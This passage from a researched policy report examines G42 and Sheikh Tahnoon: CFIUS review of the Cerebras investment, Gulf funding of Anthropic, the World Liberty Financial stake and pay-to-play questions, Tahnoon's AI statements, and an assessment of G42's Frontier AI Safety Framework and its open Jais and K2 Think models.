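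That purchase went before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks and can recommend that the president block them. The usual worry is that an investor will gain influence over a company or learn how its technology works, and G42's history with Huawei added to that worry. The two companies changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and argued that CFIUS no longer needed to review it. The review continued anyway and delayed the listing. On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

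Senate Banking Democrats call the clearance a Trump administration favour to the UAE. It came ten weeks after the inauguration, but the companies had given up the votes while Biden was still president, which made approval easier for any administration. Cerebras dropped that attempt to list in October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately. It has since expanded into the UAE, where it plans to build a supercomputer.

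Removing the votes dealt with only part of the problem, because a customer that provides 87 percent of a company's revenue can ruin it by cancelling orders, even if it owns no shares. CFIUS reviews investments and has little authority over ordinary sales contracts.

### Should AI labs take Gulf money?

AI labs that take Gulf money argue that they need a lot of capital and that a minority investor cannot tell them what to do. Semafor reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute. Anthropic is the most revealing case because it at first refused Gulf money. In 2024 it ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds, but it could not keep Abu Dhabi out entirely. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares that March, a company linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala was the largest buyer, paying about $500 million.

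In July 2025 Wired published an internal memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf after all. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He admitted that the decision would probably enrich dictators, which he called a real downside, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Amodei wanted purely financial investments. He still opposed putting the most powerful AI data centres in the Gulf, because an authoritarian government might seize or misuse them.

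Two months later Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). By February 2026 MGX was co-leading an Anthropic funding round. Anthropic has kept closer to the memo on data centres. The July 2026 export rule allows eight American companies, including OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic, to receive chips in the UAE without a licence.

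Critics of these investments worry less about the investors' voting power than about the labs' need for more funding. A lab that expects to need billions more next year has a reason not to offend a potential investor, even one who never asks for anything. Amodei acknowledged this soft power in his memo. MGX can also invest in a rival instead, since it already owns shares in three of them.

This matters less if a lab could easily replace the investor. Bloomberg reported that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered in its listing, so the company could have sold them all without MGX. Anthropic can now also raise money on the stock market, which should reduce any one investor's influence. OpenAI would find it harder to break with Abu Dhabi, because G42 is also building it a data centre.

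None of this answers the moral objection to enriching the government of MGX's chairman, which employed the hackers of Project Raven to break into activists' phones. That government has no vote, but it and MGX's other founders stand to share in the $20 billion gain on Anthropic even if the company never changes a decision to please them.

### World Liberty Financial

On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, a company tied to Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, which the Trump and Witkoff families had launched the previous September. The Wall Street Journal first reported the deal a year later.

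Senate Banking Democrats have pieced together a timeline from press reports. After the November 2024 election, Trump chose Steve Witkoff, one of World Liberty's co-founders, as his Middle East envoy. Witkoff then went to a crypto conference in the UAE and met Tahnoon. About a week after the trip, two companies named Aryam Investment 1 were formed, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi. Weeks later Aryam bought the stake. At least $187 million of the money reportedly went to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. Xiao and Edelman joined World Liberty's board, and another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became its chief strategic adviser while keeping his G42 job.

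MGX provided more business that spring. It had agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and in May World Liberty announced that MGX would pay in USD1, World Liberty's new stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, in this case one dollar. Although the $2 billion went to Binance, World Liberty stood to gain from the interest. A stablecoin issuer invests the dollars it receives for the tokens, usually in US government debt, and keeps the interest until someone cashes the tokens in.

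Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. Bloomberg estimated that a 4 percent return would bring in $80 million a year, with the Trump family entitled to about $30 million of it. Senate Banking Democrats write that the deal raised World Liberty's market capitalisation from $127 million to over $2.1 billion. Those figures appear to be the value of USD1 in circulation, which the company owes to token holders, rather than the value of the company itself.

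### Did the money buy policy?

The Democrats list ten decisions that helped the UAE after the sale, including the withdrawal of Biden's chip caps, the May 2025 framework and the approval of 35,000 chips for G42. A week after World Liberty announced the Binance payment, the Treasury announced a faster CFIUS process for trusted foreign investors, which the UAE had long wanted. The State Department approved a $1.4 billion arms sale five days later. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Binance before the end of May, and in October Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, who had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. In January 2026 MGX acquired 15 percent of TikTok's American business in a sale that needed the government's approval. The Democrats' report, *American National Security for Sale*, concludes only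 that these events "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

World Liberty denied any connection between the investment and chip policy and said neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had taken part in the deal. The White House said there was no conflict of interest. Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business.

Several of the ten decisions have other plausible explanations. Withdrawing the chip caps helped dozens of countries and pleased Nvidia, which had campaigned against them. The Securities and Exchange Commission had already dropped its case against Coinbase, an American exchange with no comparable Emirati deal, as part of a general retreat from suing crypto companies. As for the chips, the administration wanted to keep the Gulf from buying Chinese technology and to attract Emirati money. In March 2025,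 after Tahnoon's visit to the White House, the UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

On the day the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42, it approved the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. No one has reported a Saudi purchase of half of World Liberty, so a Gulf company evidently did not need such a deal to get that many chips. The comparison with Saudi Arabia is imperfect because the Trump family has business interests there too. It also does little to explain the July 2026 rule, which applied only to the UAE and exempted G42 by name.

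The president's family took a large sum from G42's chairman before the president's officials decided whether G42 could have the chips. That is a conflict of interest whatever anyone's motives were. The timing does not prove that the payment changed the decision, or even that the officials who signed the licences knew of it. G42 waited ten months for approval, which is some evidence against a bargain, but security officials who knew nothing of one could also have caused the delay. The New York Times investigated the chip and Binance deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. Tahnoon may also have bought the stake to win the family's goodwill without asking for anything specific, which would be the hardest motive to prove.

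Documents could settle more of this than further study of the timing of events. House Democrats published an interim analysis, *Professionalized Corruption* (2026), eleven days before the Journal revealed the 49 percent stake, but as the minority party they could not issue subpoenas on their own. They take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to pursue Trump's sons over World Liberty, whose token lost more than 60 percent of its value in late November, according to Raw Story's *'What in the world?' Trump sons face big trouble* (2026). A subpoena could compel World Liberty to hand over its emails and payment records, but it would be much harder to enforce against Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi.

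## What has Tahnoon said about AI, and what safety commitments has G42 made?

Sheikh Tahnoon's public statements on AI are mostly short posts on X after he has met a foreign executive, or official summaries of meetings he has chaired. More than half of the entries on the Abu Dhabi Media Office's page *Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan* announce that he chaired a board or a council. The posts appear under his name and count as his own words, but the summaries paraphrase him, and officials choose what to include.

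### His statements on AI

Tahnoon made his broadest remarks about the economy on 6 October 2026, when he chaired Abu Dhabi's AI council. The official summary, carried by Al Bayan, paraphrases him as saying that the emirate wants to help develop AI as well as adopt it. He gave priority to investment, research and foreign partnerships that would let Abu Dhabi's people and institutions create new industries.

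Tahnoon has posted about AI investment at least twice. On 28 January 2025, after meeting Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, he wrote that investing in AI strengthens the UAE's position, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed* (2025). On 12 October 2026 he wrote that he and Dan Simkowitz, co-president of Morgan Stanley, had discussed how much capital the expansion of AI would require and how AI might affect work and the world economy. They also discussed stock market listings and the growing role of digital assets. Al Bayan reported in its headline that he had declared that AI is reshaping the global economy, but his post mentions AI's economic effects only as a topic the two discussed.

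He was more specific about energy. On 9 June 2026 he met K. R. Sridhar, who runs the American power company Bloom Energy, and posted that they had discussed AI's rising demand for electricity. He wrote that it was important to diversify supply and find more efficient and reliable sources that would cut costs, Al Bayan reported. He also described data centres as strategic infrastructure for the AI economy. That is the closest any of these posts comes to discussing security, and he did not mention Iran's strikes on data centres in the UAE three months earlier.

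Some of his other remarks are known only second-hand, such as those he made privately to American officials in March 2025, and some only in outline. For example, he discussed AI and government efficiency with the former British prime minister Tony Blair in February 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon meets Tony Blair to discuss AI and government efficiency* (2026).

None of these posts and summaries addresses loss of control (people becoming unable to direct or stop an AI system), misuse, or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). The omission is no evidence of what he thinks, because he may have discussed such risks elsewhere or in private, and a note about meeting a banker is an unlikely place to mention them. Another Emirati official, AI minister Omar Al Olama, has publicly called on the major powers to agree on how to regulate AI in destructive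 weapons (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*).

A more alarming phrase comes from a 2026 Middle East Monitor headline, *UAE spymaster who wants to 'eliminate all threats' seeks an iron grip*. No speech, post or interview has been found in which Tahnoon used those words, so it is impossible to tell whether he said them or whether he was talking about AI.

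### The AI council

Tahnoon influences AI policy more through the council than through his posts. According to Al Bayan, the council is Abu Dhabi's highest authority for projects, investments and research in AI and advanced technology, and it sets the emirate's policies, strategies and priorities in the field. The crown prince, Sheikh Khaled, is its vice-chairman. Besides Al Mubarak, its secretary general, the members include G42's Peng Xiao, the minister and oil executive Sultan Al Jaber, and Faisal Al Bannai, the founder of DarkMatter.

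At its October 2026 meeting the council reviewed progress on the US–UAE campus, AI research, the training and recruitment of specialists, and support for open-source models. It also reviewed the emirate's plan to have the world's first government that relies entirely on AI by 2027. The official account reports no decision on any of these. Xiao sits on the council, and his company, G42, has a commercial interest in the government plan, which it helps to carry out as a partner, with Microsoft, in Abu Dhabi's digital strategy.

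The council's authority covers the emirate of Abu Dhabi, not the whole federation. Another of Tahnoon's brothers, Vice President Sheikh Mansour, chairs the UAE's separate Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, according to Aletihad's *UAE aims to turn AI capabilities into tangible impact on government efficiency* (2026). Al Mubarak gave the opening remarks when the president attended a session on the national AI strategy in November 2025, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President attends artificial intelligence session alongside ministers, officials* (2025).

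### What G42 promised in Seoul

G42 has made much more detailed statements about AI risk than its chairman has. On 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about the most capable general-purpose models. The list reproduced by Longterm Wiki includes G42 and one other Abu Dhabi signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre that makes the Falcon models.

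Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France, and to have people attack its models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). The framework had to set out the point at which a risk would become intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that point.

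The companies also promised to be open about their safety work, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They were to share more with trusted parties such as their home governments, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains. This is a weak check on G42 because its chairman, Tahnoon, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

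### G42's safety framework

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, days before the French summit. Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Technology Innovation Institute was not among them.

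The framework covers two dangerous capabilities. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new weapons that do substantially more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. Neither definition includes a test score that would settle a dispute. G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions", so the framework currently has no threshold for a model that escapes human control, although G42's launch announcement, carried by Aletihad, also mentioned autonomy.

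Testing starts with public and in-house benchmarks. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. Otherwise, staff run deeper tests, using better prompts, extra training and software tools to bring out everything the model can do. They may also test a model in its own language, such as Arabic or Hindi. The presumption spares a small developer from repeating expensive tests on weak models, but it is reliable only if other companies' tests are right and the benchmarks track the danger.

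The test results determine which of four levels of protection a model needs against misuse and, on a separate scale, against theft of its weights. Level 1 requires nothing special. At level 2, even a determined user should not be able to get weapons advice reliably, and theft of the weights should be highly unlikely. Levels 3 and 4 are vaguer. On the theft scale, both require security that can resist concerted attempts with state support, so it is hard to tell what level 4 adds. G42 plans to define a more advanced threshold, which would call for level 3 protection, only after a model has reached the current one. By then, the company may be in a hurry to release the model.

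If G42 cannot secure the weights well enough, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. If it cannot prevent misuse, it must "restrict" the model's deployment. This is looser than the Seoul promise not to deploy such a model at all, because it still allows a limited release.

A four-person Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all this. According to G42, its members at launch were Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer; Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI; Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk; and Martin Edelman, the general counsel. All four worked for G42, whose releases they might have to stop. The board reviews the company's most capable models and investigates possible breaches, but reports serious ones to G42's executive leadership committee, which also approves changes to the framework.

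The rules apply to G42's own models but not to what customers train or run on compute they rent from G42. Renting compute is the larger part of G42's business with American labs. Oversight of that use depends on the customer checks in the chip agreements.

### Has G42 kept its promises?

On paper, G42's framework compares well with those of larger companies. METR checked twelve frameworks for nine common elements, including thresholds, protection of the weights and conditions for halting development. G42's was one of only six that contained all nine, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The comparison doesn't measure how strong each element is.

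*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) was harsher. It scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. G42 mentions a role similar to a dedicated risk executive but doesn't describe it in detail, so it scored 25 percent on that criterion, where the median was zero. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

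METR and SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their work, both helped G42 write the framework, so neither is fully independent of the company. This did not necessarily bias the scores, and SaferAI gave the whole industry low marks, which suggests it was not being generous.

Broader reviews have also been critical. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that companies had fallen short of their Seoul promises, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concluded that the frameworks of five larger developers had "weak teeth" and that some lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

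All of these reviewers could judge what G42 wrote more easily than what it does. Evidence of what it does would have to come from the annual external reviews and transparency reports it promised, the first of which were due around February 2026. G42 promises the reports on its web page about the framework, but the only document available to download there is the framework, though the company may have published a report elsewhere. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, showed no update to G42's.

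### Jais and open models

Jais, G42's Arabic and English model, is the best-known model these rules might apply to. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a separate institution from G42, helped build it. The first version, from August 2023, had 13 billion weights, and anyone could download it. In their technical paper, the developers reported that it beat every open model then available in Arabic, and described how they had trained it to be safe. Researchers who spoke anonymously to DW in June 2026 called its results "surprisingly poor". Neither claim is strong evidence, because the developers were evaluating their own model against its 2023 competitors and DW published no scores.

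The first Jais came out eighteen months before the framework, so its developers could not have tested it against G42's biological and cyber thresholds. G42's page on the framework gives no test results for Jais or any other model. If the later versions are as weak as DW's sources suggest, G42 could probably presume them safe after the preliminary benchmarks.

K2 Think, another joint project of MBZUAI and G42, came out in September 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The announcement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifa's contribution to advancing science and technology* (2025), called it the world's most advanced open-source model of its kind, but independent researchers told DW that its performance was overstated. Its developers built that version on Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so G42 evidently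 still used free Chinese software after breaking with Chinese suppliers.

G42 wants open models to be more common and more powerful. In July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started, and Xiao said that "Frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Outside researchers can inspect an open model, and a country like the UAE can run one without a foreign company being able to switch it off. But a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and anyone who has them can train the safeguards away.

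This is hard to reconcile with G42's framework, which mentions open release only at security level 1, for models without significant risks. From level 2 up, G42 must protect the weights from theft, which would be pointless if it had already released them. G42 can follow both policies while its models are too weak to be dangerous, but if it built one that crossed a threshold, it would have to keep the weights secret or break its own rules.
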